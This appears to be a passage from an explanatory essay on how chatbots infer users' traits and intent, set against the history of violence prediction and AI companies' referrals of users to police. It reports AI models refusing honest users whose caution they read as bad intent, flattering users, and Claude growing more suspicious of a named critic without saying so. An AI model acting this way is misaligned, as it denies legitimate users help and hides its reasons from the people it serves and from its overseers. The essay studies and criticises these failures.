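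Holmov and colleagues did this for three models: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and OLMo-3-7B. For Llama, probes reading the 128 numbers predicted the model's beliefs with an average F1 score of 0.67, compared with 0.70 from the full activations and 0.32 from random numbers. They also edited *v*, for example from "male" towards "female". Llama's answer changed as intended 78% of the time, compared with 13% for random edits of the same size. This result is better evidence than a probe score alone because it shows that the model's answers depend on these numbers.

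Probes trained on messages with artificial cues, such as an opening statement of "I don't have much money", scored 0.99 on similar messages. On natural conversations they scored 0.43 for Llama, not far above the 0.34 expected from guessing. This gap is a reason for concern about testing a user model with fictional users who state their traits.

For each pair of answers, Holmov and colleagues calculated the direction from the average *v* of one group to the average *v* of the other. Four of these directions turned out to be almost the same:

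- from adversarial to benign intent
- from sceptical of AI to trusting
- from low to high tolerance of AI errors
- from a hostile to a conversational style

The directions for the four attributes had an average cosine similarity of 0.91, which corresponds to an angle of about 24 degrees. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Holmov and colleagues infer that the models organise all four attributes along a single axis.

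If they are right, the user model may lack discriminant validity. A nurse who checks every dose the chatbot gives her is sceptical and has little tolerance for errors, but she isn't an attacker. A model that hardly separates these attributes could treat her caution as a sign of bad intent. Editing one attribute in Llama also changed its answers about the others 37% of the time on average, which gives some further support. Holmov and colleagues also found that the intent a model infers affects whether it refuses a request, so this mistake could lead it to refuse an honest user.

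A less worrying explanation is that the directions are similar because of the mix of data. Suppose a model labels 80% of the WildJailbreak senders adversarial and only 5% of the WildChat users. Almost all the "adversarial" users then come from WildJailbreak and most of the "benign" users from WildChat, so the direction between the two groups' averages largely reflects the difference between the datasets. If the model also labels the WildJailbreak senders hostile and sceptical more often, the directions for those attributes will resemble the first one even if the model represents the attributes separately. The criminal-face studies had the same weakness when their mugshots and ordinary photographs came from different sources. Recalculating the four directions within WildChat alone would show how much of the similarity remains.

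The wording of the questions could also explain some of it. In one version, the option for adversarial intent was "abusive", which is close in meaning to a "hostile" style. Or the attributes may really go together, if people who attack chatbots are also ruder and more distrustful. A model that had learned this pattern would be right on average but still unfair to the nurse.

A model may still be able to distinguish the attributes when their average directions are similar, because the remaining difference may be enough for later layers to use. A direct test would start with conversations with sceptical users, vary only their purpose, then only their scepticism, and check which of the model's representations of the user change.

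Two other results don't establish that the beliefs are sound. The answers about intent agreed across different wordings of the question 92% to 95% of the time, which shows reliability, but a stable prejudice would also produce consistent answers. The three models also organised users in similar ways, which could be because they learned from overlapping internet text.

### Suspicion learned from descriptions of users

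When a conversation reveals little about the user, a model has to rely on a default. Holmov and colleagues decoded the average of all their user representations and got a male, European, middle-income user with no political leaning and benign intent, though only the benign intent was decoded with high confidence.

That default depends on training. When Kumar and colleagues trained a copy of a model on documents about exploitative users, it attributed bad intent to 78% of benign requests. It did the same for 99% of the dual-use requests in OpenSafeIntent, compared with at most 23% for copies trained on other descriptions of users.

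Bayes' rule shows why a change in background expectations could do this. Suppose a request is ten times as common among malicious users as among others. If a model starts by assuming that one user in 1,000 is malicious, the request should raise its estimate of the probability that this user is malicious to about 1%. If it starts from one in two, the same request should raise the estimate to about 91%.

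The altered model went further than a high starting estimate would justify. Kumar and colleagues placed five earlier requests from the same fictional user before each dual-use request. The other copies made negative judgements 26 to 29 percentage points more often after an exploitative history than after a helpful one. In the altered copy, the type of history made no difference, and a helpful one didn't lower the 99% even though that figure had plenty of room to fall.

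Training on bleak material in general doesn't explain the result, because control models that Kumar and colleagues trained on accounts of blameless misfortunes came to suspect users at a much lower rate. The altered model's distrust was mainly of people. In a game about sharing money, it sent an average of $0.08 to a person with a record of returning little, but $7.19 to a random device with the same record. This comparison was less distinctive when they repeated the experiment on a second model, OLMo.

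A model's suspicion of a user can therefore come from training text about users in general, before that user types anything. Kumar and colleagues point out that AI companies publish reports on fraud and other misuse, and that later models may learn from them. But the researchers deliberately altered their models with thousands of documents that all made the same claim, so the 78% is not an estimate for any public chatbot. Nobody knows how much ordinary training text, with its mixture of stories about users, raises or lowers a model's suspicion.

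Kumar and colleagues also used statements about cities and translations to find a direction in the original model's activations that separates true statements from false ones. Each altered copy represented its own account of chatbot users as more true than the rival accounts. A probe would therefore have correctly shown that one copy "believed" most users were exploiters, a claim the researchers had made up.

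### Assumptions that models do not state

Such assumptions rarely appear in a chatbot's replies unless somebody asks about them, so a company may not notice them by reading those replies. In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) asked models to list their three most likely descriptions of the user, with a probability for each. For requests about personal conflicts and other advice, the most frequent two-word phrase in the answers was "seeking validation". Using probes based on such answers, Cheng and colleagues found directions in the activations that they could use to change how much the model flattered people. This suggests that the stated assumptions have some connection to what drives the replies.

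People judged the descriptions for a sample of 90 prompts. When shown a model's first, fifth and tenth choices, they picked the first more than 40% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. The difference was statistically significant for only two of the models. The judges knew nothing about the writer beyond the prompt, so they could tell whether a description was plausible but not whether it was true.

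Cheng and colleagues also found that people expect objective information more often when they put a question to an AI than when they put the same question to another person. Models learn largely from conversations between people, so a chatbot could correctly learn what "did I do something wrong?" usually means between friends and still misjudge a user who wants a blunt answer.

Models can also make assumptions about users from their names. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, in *user awareness in frontier models*, gave Claude, a model made by Anthropic, the same tasks under 280 user identities, so that any difference would come from the identity. On borderline requests, Claude expressed suspicion 14 percentage points more often when the user was Emily Bender, a linguist known for criticising the AI industry, than when the user had an ordinary name. Yet Claude explicitly mentioned recognising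 the user in only 118 of 14,066 records of its reasoning. The researchers had only summaries of that reasoning, which may have left some mentions out.

A newer method from Anthropic, published in the Transformer Circuits Thread, tries to put a model's activations directly into words. One copy of the model describes the activations, a second copy reconstructs them from the description, and training rewards a close reconstruction. The descriptions reveal traits such as the user's gender. But the training doesn't directly reward faithful descriptions, so an auditor should treat an alarming one as a lead to check by other means.

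### Checking inferences against users' own reports

Researchers can ask users about some of their attributes. Choi and colleagues trained a decoder, which is similar to a probe but more flexible, to answer questions about Llama's user model. They tested it on real conversations with users who had stated their gender in a survey. The decoder matched the users' answers 61% of the time, compared with 56% for asking Llama directly. The decoder matched Llama's revealed belief 73% of the time.

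The decoder was therefore better at identifying what the model had inferred about the user than at describing the user, as Choi and colleagues intended. Improving the decoder would not fix the model's mistakes. Suppose a decoder identifies the model's inference correctly 95% of the time, and the inference is right for 60% of users. If there are two possible answers and the errors are independent, the decoder will be right about the user 59% of the time (0.95 × 0.60 + 0.05 × 0.40).

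More conversation doesn't guarantee a good inference. Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks, averaging 90 queries each. Two models then inferred each student's political views from these conversations. The students rated GPT-4.1 Mini's inferences at least somewhat accurate in 71% of cases, and Claude Sonnet 4's in 45%. Both models were given the same conversations, so much of what they concluded must have depended on the model.

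Ratings like these are open to the problem that Forer demonstrated with his identical personality sketches. In *Evaluating Personal Information Output from Conversational Interactions in Generative AI Systems* (2026), a small pilot study, chatbots described every participant's personality and values, and about 73% of these descriptions got high ratings for accuracy. The share was 60% for names, which are much harder to keep vague, and 50% for places of origin. The chatbots are unlikely to have known people's values better than their names, so the gap probably arose because a vague description of someone's values is easier to agree with.

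A stricter method compares the inferences with answers that users gave separately. Zhu and colleagues did this with a personality questionnaire and found that the models' ratings matched the answers only weakly. Jain and colleagues had also asked the students about their politics when they enrolled, so each inference could be compared directly with the student's earlier answer.

Users' own answers can't show whether a model has inferred harmful intent correctly. A user whom a chatbot wrongly represents as female can correct it and has little reason to lie. But a man planning an attack will deny it, and so will a man whom the model has misjudged. Even if the company could read the model's representation of each man perfectly, it would still need evidence of what they went on to do to check whether that representation was accurate.

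## Follow-up evidence: what happened to people judged dangerous or ill-intentioned

Checking a judgement that someone is dangerous requires seeing what he does next. That is often impossible, because people who make such judgements usually act on them. If a hospital keeps a patient locked up and he never attacks anyone, his doctors can't tell whether they misjudged him or prevented an attack.

Researchers speak of selective labels when outcomes are missing or altered because someone acted on the prediction. Suppose a hospital assesses 1,000 patients, releases 600 as safe and keeps 400 as dangerous. Over the next three years, 30 of the released patients assault somebody, so the hospital knows that 5% of the people it judged safe were violent. It has no such figure for the 400 it kept, so it can't tell from its records how good the doctors' judgement is. If 200 of the 400 would have attacked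 someone, the doctors are very good at telling the two groups apart. If only 20 would have, the rate is also 5% and the doctors' judgement is worthless.

Training a model on those records doesn't solve the problem. If the developer leaves out the 400 detained patients, the model learns only about people whom doctors considered safe. Labeling all 400 as violent instead teaches the model to imitate the doctors' judgments.

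Monahan's late-1970s review, *The Prediction of Violent Criminal Behavior*, lists this lack of feedback among the reasons clinicians predict violence far too often. Another is that psychiatrists get bad publicity for releasing someone who later attacks, but seldom suffer for detaining someone harmless.

A fair test needs people whom experts judged dangerous and who were released anyway. No hospital would release them as an experiment, but American courts forced several states to do something close to it.

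### The Baxstrom patients

Police in Rochester, New York, arrested Johnnie Baxstrom for assault in 1958. While he was serving his sentence, officials moved him to a hospital for mentally ill convicts. His sentence ended in December 1961, but the state kept him there because psychiatrists considered him too dangerous for an ordinary mental hospital. In *Baxstrom v. Herold* (1966), the U.S. Supreme Court held that New York had denied him equal protection by not giving him the jury trial and the review of his dangerousness that the law allowed other people.

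New York then had to move nearly a thousand other patients from its two hospitals for the "criminally insane" to civil hospitals, where staff prepared secure wards and took judo lessons. According to *Operation Baxstrom After One Year*, the civil hospitals had released over 200 of the patients within a year and certified only seven as too dangerous to stay.

Henry Steadman, a sociologist at the state's mental health department, followed the patients for four years with Joseph Cocozza and other colleagues. Steadman's *Implications from the Baxstrom Experience* reports that only 26 of the 967 patients ever went back to a hospital for the criminally insane. In a sample of 246 that the researchers studied more closely, about 20% had some record of assault during the four years, in hospital or outside. The civil hospitals released 121 of the 246, who spent an average of 28.5 months in the community.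 Police arrested 21 of those released (17%) and courts convicted nine (7%). Monahan notes that only one conviction was for a violent act.

These results show that many of the people the state was holding in 1966 weren't dangerous by then, but not that the psychiatrists had no ability to judge dangerousness. Steadman also studied 359 patients whom psychiatrists had approved for transfer in the two years before the ruling. Of these patients, 6% had a recorded assault, compared with 20% of the Baxstrom patients. Police arrested 12% of those who were later released, compared with 17% of the released Baxstrom patients. Age could explain much of this difference, because the approved group was 58 on average and the Baxstrom men were 48. Many in the approved group also died during the follow-up.

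Rappeport, a court psychiatrist in Baltimore, suggested in *A Response to "Implications from the Baxstrom Experience"* that the predictions were out of date rather than wrong from the start. The patients had spent an average of 14 years in these hospitals, and people become less violent with age. He also thought that people who had endured these hospitals would behave well to avoid going back. If he was right, the study is little evidence about the original judgements. But the state was still relying on them in 1966, and by then they were wrong for most of the patients.

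*The Community Adjustment and Criminal Activity of the Baxstrom Patients* (1972) found that four years after the transfer, about half the patients were still in civil hospitals, 27% were in the community and 14% were dead. Since the civil hospitals chose whom to release, selective labels could have returned at this stage. But Steadman found that the hospitals released patients with a record of assault almost as often as the others. Whether someone outside was willing to take the patient in mattered more.

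Even with hindsight, Steadman couldn't pick out the few patients who caused serious trouble. The 26 who went back were 33 years old on average, compared with 47 for the whole group, and had worse criminal records. The researchers scored those records from 0 to 15, using items such as earlier imprisonment and violent convictions. The men who went back averaged 9.2, against 6.0 for all the men. But more than 90% of the patients who scored 9 or higher never went back.

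### The Dixon release and the studies of clinical judgement

Something similar happened in Pennsylvania after seven patients sued on behalf of everyone in Farview State Hospital. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Pennsylvania decided the case, *Dixon v. Attorney General of Commonwealth of Pennsylvania*, in 1971. Terence Thornberry and Joseph Jacoby followed 438 patients who went free as a result. Monahan reports that 14% of them injured another person within four years. *A Base Expectancy Model for Forensic Release Decisions* (Cohen, McEwen and colleagues, 1986) gives the rearrest rate from this follow-up as 24%, which includes arrests for non-violent offences.

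Cohen and colleagues compare such figures with arrests among ordinary mental patients whom New York released in 1975. About 14% of those with one earlier arrest were arrested again, and 41% of those with two or more. The comparison is rough because the follow-up periods differ, but a patient's number of earlier arrests seems to have predicted later arrests better than the label "criminally insane" did.

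Four of the studies in Monahan's review allow a comparison between people whom experts or officials judged dangerous and people whom they judged safe:

| People assessed | Outcome counted | Judged dangerous | Judged safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts offenders | Serious assault within five years | 35% | 8% |
| Patients at Maryland's Patuxent Institution | Any new offence within three years | 39–46% | 7% |
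| New York defendants unfit for trial | Arrest for a violent offence within three years | 14% | 16% |
| California parolees | Violent crime within one year | 0.31% | 0.28% |

In Massachusetts, Harry Kozol's team had at least two psychiatrists, two psychologists and a social worker examine each offender. The team was wrong about 32 of the 49 people it called dangerous, but those 49 were more than four times as likely to commit a serious assault as the people it called safe, so its judgement did have predictive value. The Patuxent figures look even better, but the patients whom its staff approved also had outpatient treatment and supervision, which may have kept some of them from reoffending. In the other two studies, the judgements made almost no difference.

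Some apparent false alarms may have been correct, because much violence never leads to an arrest. Measured accuracy also depends on which offences count as violence. Monahan describes one attempt to predict "assaultive behaviour" that was correct for 16% of the people it picked out when the outcome was homicide, assault or rape. The figure rose to 53% when researchers also counted robbery, kidnapping, all sex offences, weapons offences and disturbing the peace. A company could similarly make its classifier look more accurate by counting every later breach of its rules as "violence".

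The opposite mismatch makes experts look less accurate than they are. An American court once accepted that writing bad cheques could be dangerous enough to justify keeping someone in hospital. If a psychiatrist uses that definition and a researcher counts only assaults, the researcher will record every correct prediction of bad cheques as a false alarm.

### Monahan's 1981 review and Barefoot v. Estelle

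Monahan's widely cited 1981 monograph, *Clinical Prediction of Violent Behavior*, reported that in the best studies, psychiatrists and psychologists were right in no more than one out of three predictions of violence over several years. This figure applied to people in institutions who had a history of violence and a diagnosis of mental illness.

The monograph also advises clinicians to start from the base rate and move away from it only as far as reliable evidence justifies. If 10% of a group will probably be violent and the evidence about one member is poor, the estimate for that person should stay close to 10%. More evidence doesn't always help. In one experiment, psychologists predicted students' grades more accurately from four facts than from the same four plus 18 others, but felt more confident with all 22. A reviewer with a user's entire chat history could easily become more confident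 and less accurate in the same way.

Two years later, the Supreme Court considered Monahan's number in the case of Thomas Barefoot, whom a Texas jury had convicted of murdering a police officer. Before he could be sentenced to death, the jury had to decide whether he would probably commit more violent crimes and remain a threat to society. The prosecution called two psychiatrists, neither of whom had examined him. They answered questions about a hypothetical man with Barefoot's history, and both predicted further violence. One put the chance at "one hundred percent and absolute".

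In *Barefoot v. Estelle* (1983), the American Psychiatric Association told the U.S. Supreme Court in a brief that long-term predictions of dangerousness were too unreliable for psychiatrists to give as expert evidence. The majority allowed them because it saw no convincing evidence that such testimony was almost entirely unreliable, and it trusted opposing lawyers and witnesses to expose its faults. *Their Futures, So Full of Dread* (Perlin et al., 2024) calls the ruling the Court's most widely criticised on criminal procedure in modern times.

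The criticism seems fair. If clinicians who examined their patients were right at most a third of the time, the witnesses had no basis for certainty about a man they had never met. Texas executed Barefoot in 1984, so nobody could check the prediction.

Mossman (2000), in *Assessing the Risk of Violence*, points out that both sides in the case relied on Monahan. The majority called him the leading thinker on the subject, and Justice Blackmun's dissent used his finding that such predictions are wrong two times out of three. Predictions with that error rate can still be better than guesses, though many people took the finding to mean they were not. Only 11% of the 435 offenders in Kozol's follow-up were violent, so someone who picked names at random would have been right about 11% of the time, while Kozol's team was right 35% of the time.

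Mossman converted the results of four of the long-term studies into AUCs, which don't depend directly on the base rate. The AUCs ranged from 0.48 to 0.82 and averaged 0.67. Predictions covering only the next few days averaged 0.69, so clinicians apparently predicted violence years ahead almost as well as violence days ahead.

### Structured risk instruments

Researchers responded to these results by giving clinicians fixed lists of risk factors to rate. Actuarial instruments combine the ratings by a fixed rule, while structured professional judgement leaves the final decision to the clinician. The HCR-20, which uses structured professional judgement, has 20 items about a person's history, current mental state and future circumstances.

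One argument for a fixed rule is that it is consistent. Monahan describes an experiment in which the psychologist Lewis Goldberg built a statistical model of how psychologists diagnosed psychosis from test results. He then had the psychologists and the model diagnose new cases, and the model did better, although it was based only on their earlier diagnoses. A tired or distracted psychologist may judge the same case differently on another day, but the model gives the same answer each time. However, the model also reproduces any prejudice the psychologists share, as does a classifier trained on contractors' marks.

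Follow-up studies support the instruments to a limited extent. Mossman concludes that simple actuarial methods usually predict violence better than clinical judgement does, as they do in other tasks, and gives one example with an AUC of 0.77. *Risk of Violence by Psychiatric Patients* also treats it as settled that a range of methods predict violence better than chance. An instrument can also be inspected, so a defence lawyer can ask why an item is on the list and how many points it added.

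In *Use of risk assessment instruments to predict violence and antisocial behaviour* (2012), the psychiatrist Seena Fazel and colleagues pooled 73 samples covering 24,827 people. Of the people rated moderate or high risk by tools for predicting violence, a median of 41% went on to offend violently. Of those rated low risk, 91% did not. Fazel and colleagues concluded that the tools could help to identify low-risk people but should not be the only basis for detention, sentencing or release.

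Both percentages depend on who was in the samples. In a group where 9% of people become violent, an instrument that rated everyone low-risk would also be right 91% of the time. The 41% comes mostly from people who had already offended or were in psychiatric care, and it would be much lower among ordinary chatbot users.

Machine learning has not clearly improved on this. Kozhevnikova, Yukhnenko and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning for violence prediction*, reviewed 38 studies of 40 models, covering more than two million people. Their abstract gives AUCs from 0.68 to 0.99, although their list of studies includes two lower values, 0.63 and 0.65. Only three studies tested a model on data from another place or period, and accuracy fell every time:

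| Model | AUC in original data | AUC in new data |
|---|---|---|
| General criminal violence, United States | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Violent reoffending within six months, United States | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| Violent reoffending within two years, United States | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| General violent behaviour, from text, United States | 0.98 | 0.91 |

Small samples are one likely reason for the highest scores. Half the models had fewer than ten violent cases for each variable, while the reviewers' standard was at least 20. One model of violence in hospital had 26 violent cases and 67 variables, and its reported AUC was 0.91. With so few cases, a model can easily fit chance patterns in the sample. In six studies, information used to predict the outcome may also have been used to define it.

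Kozhevnikova, Fazel and colleagues don't recommend any current model for use. They also doubt that complex models will beat simple ones on ordinary records such as age and past convictions. A user-risk classifier works on text, which gives complex models more to learn from. That makes it worth testing against users' later behaviour, but doesn't show that it works.

### Behaviour detection at American airports

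Evidence about intent is scarcer. One of the largest attempts to detect intent was SPOT, a US Transportation Security Administration programme that trained officers to watch airport queues for signs of stress, fear and deception. Officers gave passengers points for each sign, questioned those with enough points, and called the police if the total rose further.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined SPOT's results in *Efforts to Validate TSA's Passenger Screening Behavior Detection Program Underway* (2010). About two billion passengers boarded at SPOT airports between 2004 and 2008. Officers picked out roughly 152,000 of them and referred 14,000 to the police, who arrested about 1,100. Most of the arrests were for immigration offences, outstanding warrants or false documents, and the auditors couldn't establish that SPOT had caught any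 terrorists. At least 16 people whom the authorities later linked to terrorist plots had travelled through SPOT airports, though nobody knows whether they showed any of the signs officers looked for.

Passengers with false passports have good reason to be afraid, so these arrests may mean that officers can sometimes recognise fear. They are hardly evidence that officers can recognise a plan to attack an aircraft. The programme has the same construct problem as the polygraph, because innocent people get nervous too.

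*TSA Should Limit Future Funding for Behavior Detection Activities* (2013) cites reviews covering more than 400 studies, which found that people detect deception from behaviour no better than chance, or only slightly better. The auditors also interviewed 25 SPOT officers, 21 of whom said that some of the signs were subjective. Referral rates varied widely between airports.

The government had tried to validate SPOT by comparing it with random selection. The design was sensible because random checks show what officers find among passengers they would otherwise have let through. The study favoured SPOT, but the auditors rejected its conclusion, partly because the data were unreliable. The agency had spent about $900 million on the programme since 2007.

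The agency later revised its list to 36 signs and cited 178 sources for them. In *TSA Does Not Have Valid Evidence Supporting Most of the Revised Behavioral Indicators* (2017), the auditors found that 175 of the sources provided no valid evidence for the signs they were meant to support, and that 28 of the signs had no valid support. This doesn't prove the signs are useless, because terrorists are so rare among passengers that the agency could hardly have shown success even with a good method.

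### What a low base rate does to a good test

The National Research Council's report on the polygraph shows the effect of rarity with an invented group of 10,000 employees, ten of whom are spies. It assumes a polygraph with an AUC of 0.90, which is slightly better than the typical laboratory result, and compares two thresholds:

| | Spies who fail | Innocent employees who fail | Spies who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
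| **Threshold set to catch most spies** | 8 | 1,598 | 2 |
| **Threshold set to avoid false alarms** | 2 | 39 | 8 |

At the first threshold, only about one in 200 people who fail is a spy. At the second, about one in 20 is, but eight of the ten spies pass and may then be trusted more than before.

A chatbot company faces a much lower base rate. Suppose it has 100 million accounts and 100 of their owners are planning an attack. Its classifier has a true positive rate, or sensitivity, of 90%, and it correctly leaves 99.9% of everyone else unflagged, which is its specificity. If *p* is the base rate, the positive predictive value is

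(sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)).

The classifier flags 90 users who are planning an attack and about 100,000 (0.1%) of the other 99,999,900. Only about one flagged user in 1,100 is planning an attack (a positive predictive value of 0.09%), so the company has no basis for treating everyone it flags as a threat. For even half the flags to be right, the specificity would have to be about 99.9999%.

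This calculation doesn't show that the classifier measures the wrong thing. A flagged user is about 900 times as likely to be a planner as a user chosen at random, so the flag is very informative. If the company applied the same model, with the same construct and label, to 1,000 people of whom 100 were planners, it would flag 90 planners and about one other person, and 99% of its flags would be right. Mossman makes a similar point with airport metal detectors. Nearly all their alarms are false in the sense that the passenger has no weapon, but they are good at detecting metal, and a false alarm delays the passenger by only a minute or two.

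A high positive predictive value doesn't establish validity. If 60% of a prison's inmates will commit another violent offence, a system that flags inmates at random will be correct for about 60% of those it flags.

What the company can do with its 100,000 flags depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If a reviewer needs ten minutes for each account, eight or nine full-time reviewers could read them all in a year. Suppose they confirm 90% of the planners and wrongly confirm 1% of the others. They would then have confirmed 81 planners and about 1,000 harmless people, so about one in 13 confirmed users would be a planner. This assumes that the reviewers' mistakes are unrelated to the classifier's. If the same violent language in novels causes both to make mistakes, the reviewers will wrongly confirm many more people.

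The company would also struggle to check whether its classifier catches 90% of planners. If it does, the ten it misses are scattered among 99.9 million unflagged accounts. If the company followed 100,000 of those users, chosen at random, for a year, the sample would have only about a 1% chance of including even one planner. Following the flagged users is easier, but if the company has suspended them or called the police, it has the same problem of selective labels as the hospital.

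## Evidence from AI companies that assess users for risk

Real AI companies have the same difficulties as the hypothetical one, and some of their judgements about users have led to arrests. So far the companies have published descriptions of their procedures and some counts. Most of what outsiders know about particular cases comes from police, courts and journalists.

### From an automated flag to the police

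OpenAI's post *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) explains how the company deals with users who may be violent. Automated systems scan what people write and how they use their accounts. They include classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which recognises copies of known files. Trained staff read anything these systems flag, along with the surrounding conversation and any relevant pattern in the user's earlier behaviour. They can dismiss the case, ban the user or pass the case on for closer investigation. Banned users can appeal. In the closer investigation, OpenAI assesses the overall risk using "structured criteria", which the post doesn't list, and asks mental health and behavioural experts about difficult cases. It notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

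The judgement shifts from the text to the person at the first human review. Reviewers decide whether the activity breaks OpenAI's rules "and/or indicates that a user may carry out an act of violence". A colleague can check whether a user broke the rules, for example by asking for help planning a bombing, by rereading the messages. Rereading won't confirm that the user may carry out an act of violence, because that is a forecast. Because one review covers both questions, a count of bans for violence wouldn't show how many of the banned users the reviewers thought were dangerous.

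An earlier OpenAI post blurred the distinction between what users write and what they intend even more, describing how reviewers are sent the conversations of "users who are planning to harm others". But an automated system detects only messages, and the reviewers are supposed to find out whether the sender is planning anything. The April post is more careful and acknowledges that automated systems may not fully capture intent.

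### The Tumbler Ridge case

In June 2025, OpenAI's systems flagged the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026) reports that she had described scenarios involving gun violence over several days. About a dozen employees debated what to do, and some urged leaders to alert the Canadian police. The leaders decided not to. OpenAI banned the account but concluded that it did not show a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others, which was the threshold for a referral.

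According to the authorities, Van Rootselaar killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home on 10 February 2026, then five students and a teacher at the local school, and then herself. She was 18. Around two dozen other people were injured. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town in April.

Victims' families and people who were at the school have sued OpenAI. Their central allegation, reported in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026), is that the company's investigators found a credible threat and recommended telling the police, but the public relations team overruled them. OpenAI denies this and says public relations played no part. The dispute matters for judging the assessment because, on the plaintiffs' account, the investigators recognised the danger and the failure came afterwards, while on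 OpenAI's account, the company applied its threshold and she fell below it.

Two weeks after the shooting, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to the Canadian government that the company had not found "credible and imminent planning" in June 2025. OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, so that reviewers could refer a user who had not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would report the account to the police under the new criteria.

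### What one missed case can show

OpenAI's threshold missed someone who later killed eight people, but the reviewers may have applied it correctly. The attack came eight months after the ban, and nobody has shown that Van Rootselaar was about to attack anyone in June 2025. Imminent risk may have been the wrong thing to assess. The new criteria still refer to it, without saying how many days or months "imminent" covers.

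The Tumbler Ridge case also can't show whether the new criteria are better. Suppose 2,000 accounts a year contain messages like hers and one of their owners carries out an attack. Criteria loose enough to catch that person would also report 1,999 others to the police. If only 20 accounts a year contained such messages, the same criteria would report 19 others, which many people would accept. The case would look the same in both situations. To find out which is closer to the truth, OpenAI would have to learn what happened to the other users who wrote similar messages.

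O'Leary's letter says that OpenAI began refining its criteria several months before, so the company may not have written them to fit this case. But whoever decided that the new criteria cover the June 2025 account already knew what its owner had done. In a fairer test, reviewers who didn't recognise the case would assess the owner's messages mixed with those of similar users who harmed nobody, with all names removed.

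The flag is some evidence in the system's favour, because if OpenAI flags only a tiny share of accounts, it is unlikely to have flagged a future killer by luck. The strength of this evidence depends on how many attackers used ChatGPT without triggering a flag, and nobody has published a list of such attackers.

The staff debate may be evidence that reviewers can't judge these conversations reliably, but the employees could have agreed about the danger and disagreed about privacy or what the rules required. To find out whether they agreed about the danger, the company would have needed to ask each of them separately, before the discussion, how likely an attack was.

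It is also unclear what a referral would have achieved. The police had already visited Van Rootselaar's home several times over mental-health concerns and had removed guns from it for a time. They might have learned nothing useful from OpenAI, or they might have done more after reading the messages.

OpenAI's failure to detect Van Rootselaar's second account is much easier to assess. The company tries to recognise banned users who come back, but it discovered this account only after her name became public.

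### Referrals and arrests since then

Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. OpenAI said in February, in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), that more than 900 million people used ChatGPT each week, so the referrals amount to roughly one for every 4.5 million weekly users.

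The company clearly doesn't report everyone who writes about violence, but readers can infer little else from the number of users it reported. If 150 of the 200 reported users were planning attacks, the positive predictive value is 75%, and if two were, it is 1%. If the company reports more users next quarter, the reason could be more danger, better detection or looser criteria.

OpenAI says the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, and cites two news stories. One concerns a 36-year-old Brazilian farmer accused of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil. The man spent 54 days in custody and was then released with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer says he is not guilty and that OpenAI handed over only what he typed, without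 ChatGPT's replies. If so, investigators lacked context that can change how a remark reads, such as the chatbot having just suggested a piece of fiction.

*챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026), an article on a South Korean news site, describes a Florida case in which a 25-year-old financial analyst told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. He had noted the places she often went and talked of waiting for her in a car park. He also said he had bought several guns, although his lawyer later said he owned none. OpenAI reported him, and he was arrested, pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation. His plea establishes that he committed an offence, but it is still unknown whether he would have killed her.

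Anthropic has also reported users. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts two cases. In one, a man in San Francisco told Claude on a Friday in August that he had bought a rifle, and named Anthropic's chief executive as his target. The company told the police the following Tuesday. The man says he was joking, and as of 4 September the police had neither arrested nor charged him. Anthropic described the episode as its safeguards "working as intended". That may be true of the procedure, but it doesn't show whether the man was dangerous.

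In the other case, a woman in Florida allegedly told Claude that she would shoot up a sheriff's office, and later that she had a new gun. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* that she is charged with making a written threat of violence. The sheriff says she told investigators that she used Claude like a diary. Because the alleged offence is writing the threat, even a conviction would mostly confirm that she wrote it, and would be weak evidence that Anthropic can predict violence.

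Arrests are generally a poor criterion for judging these systems, because the company's report starts the investigation. Polygraph studies that rely on confessions have much the same problem. An arrest is better evidence if the police find something the reviewers could not have seen, such as a gun bought that week or a map of the victim's route to work.

### What the companies have published

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) went through the October post that disclosed the referrals and noted what it left out. Together with the April post, it leaves the public record looking like this:

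| Evidence | What OpenAI's two posts provide |
|---|---|
| Referrals to police | More than 200 in one quarter, with no earlier figure for comparison |
| What happened to the people referred | Links to two news stories |
| Bans for violence, and successful appeals | No figures |
| Harmless users whom reviewers judged dangerous | No figures |
| Dangerous users whom the system missed | No figures |
| Agreement between reviewers | No figures |

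In a separate post about sensitive conversations, OpenAI reported that safe responses in cases of possible harm to others improved by 52% in tests of one model, GPT-5.5 Instant. The summaries that carry safety information from one conversation to the next scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy. These figures measure ChatGPT's replies and summaries, not how often decisions to ban or report people are wrong.

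More evidence may come in early 2027, when OpenAI plans to publish the first of its twice-yearly Community Safety Reports, covering the second half of 2026. It has promised "relevant data" and anonymised examples but, as Rijo points out, hasn't committed to any particular measure. The examples would help outsiders understand what reviewers look for, but they can't show how often reviewers are wrong, because the company will choose them.

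Anthropic has been no more open about its threshold. Brinsa complains that its policies cover what the company may do but not who decides, how quickly, or what happens to conversations that fall below the threshold. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that the only people looking at safety systems are the ones who make money from them.

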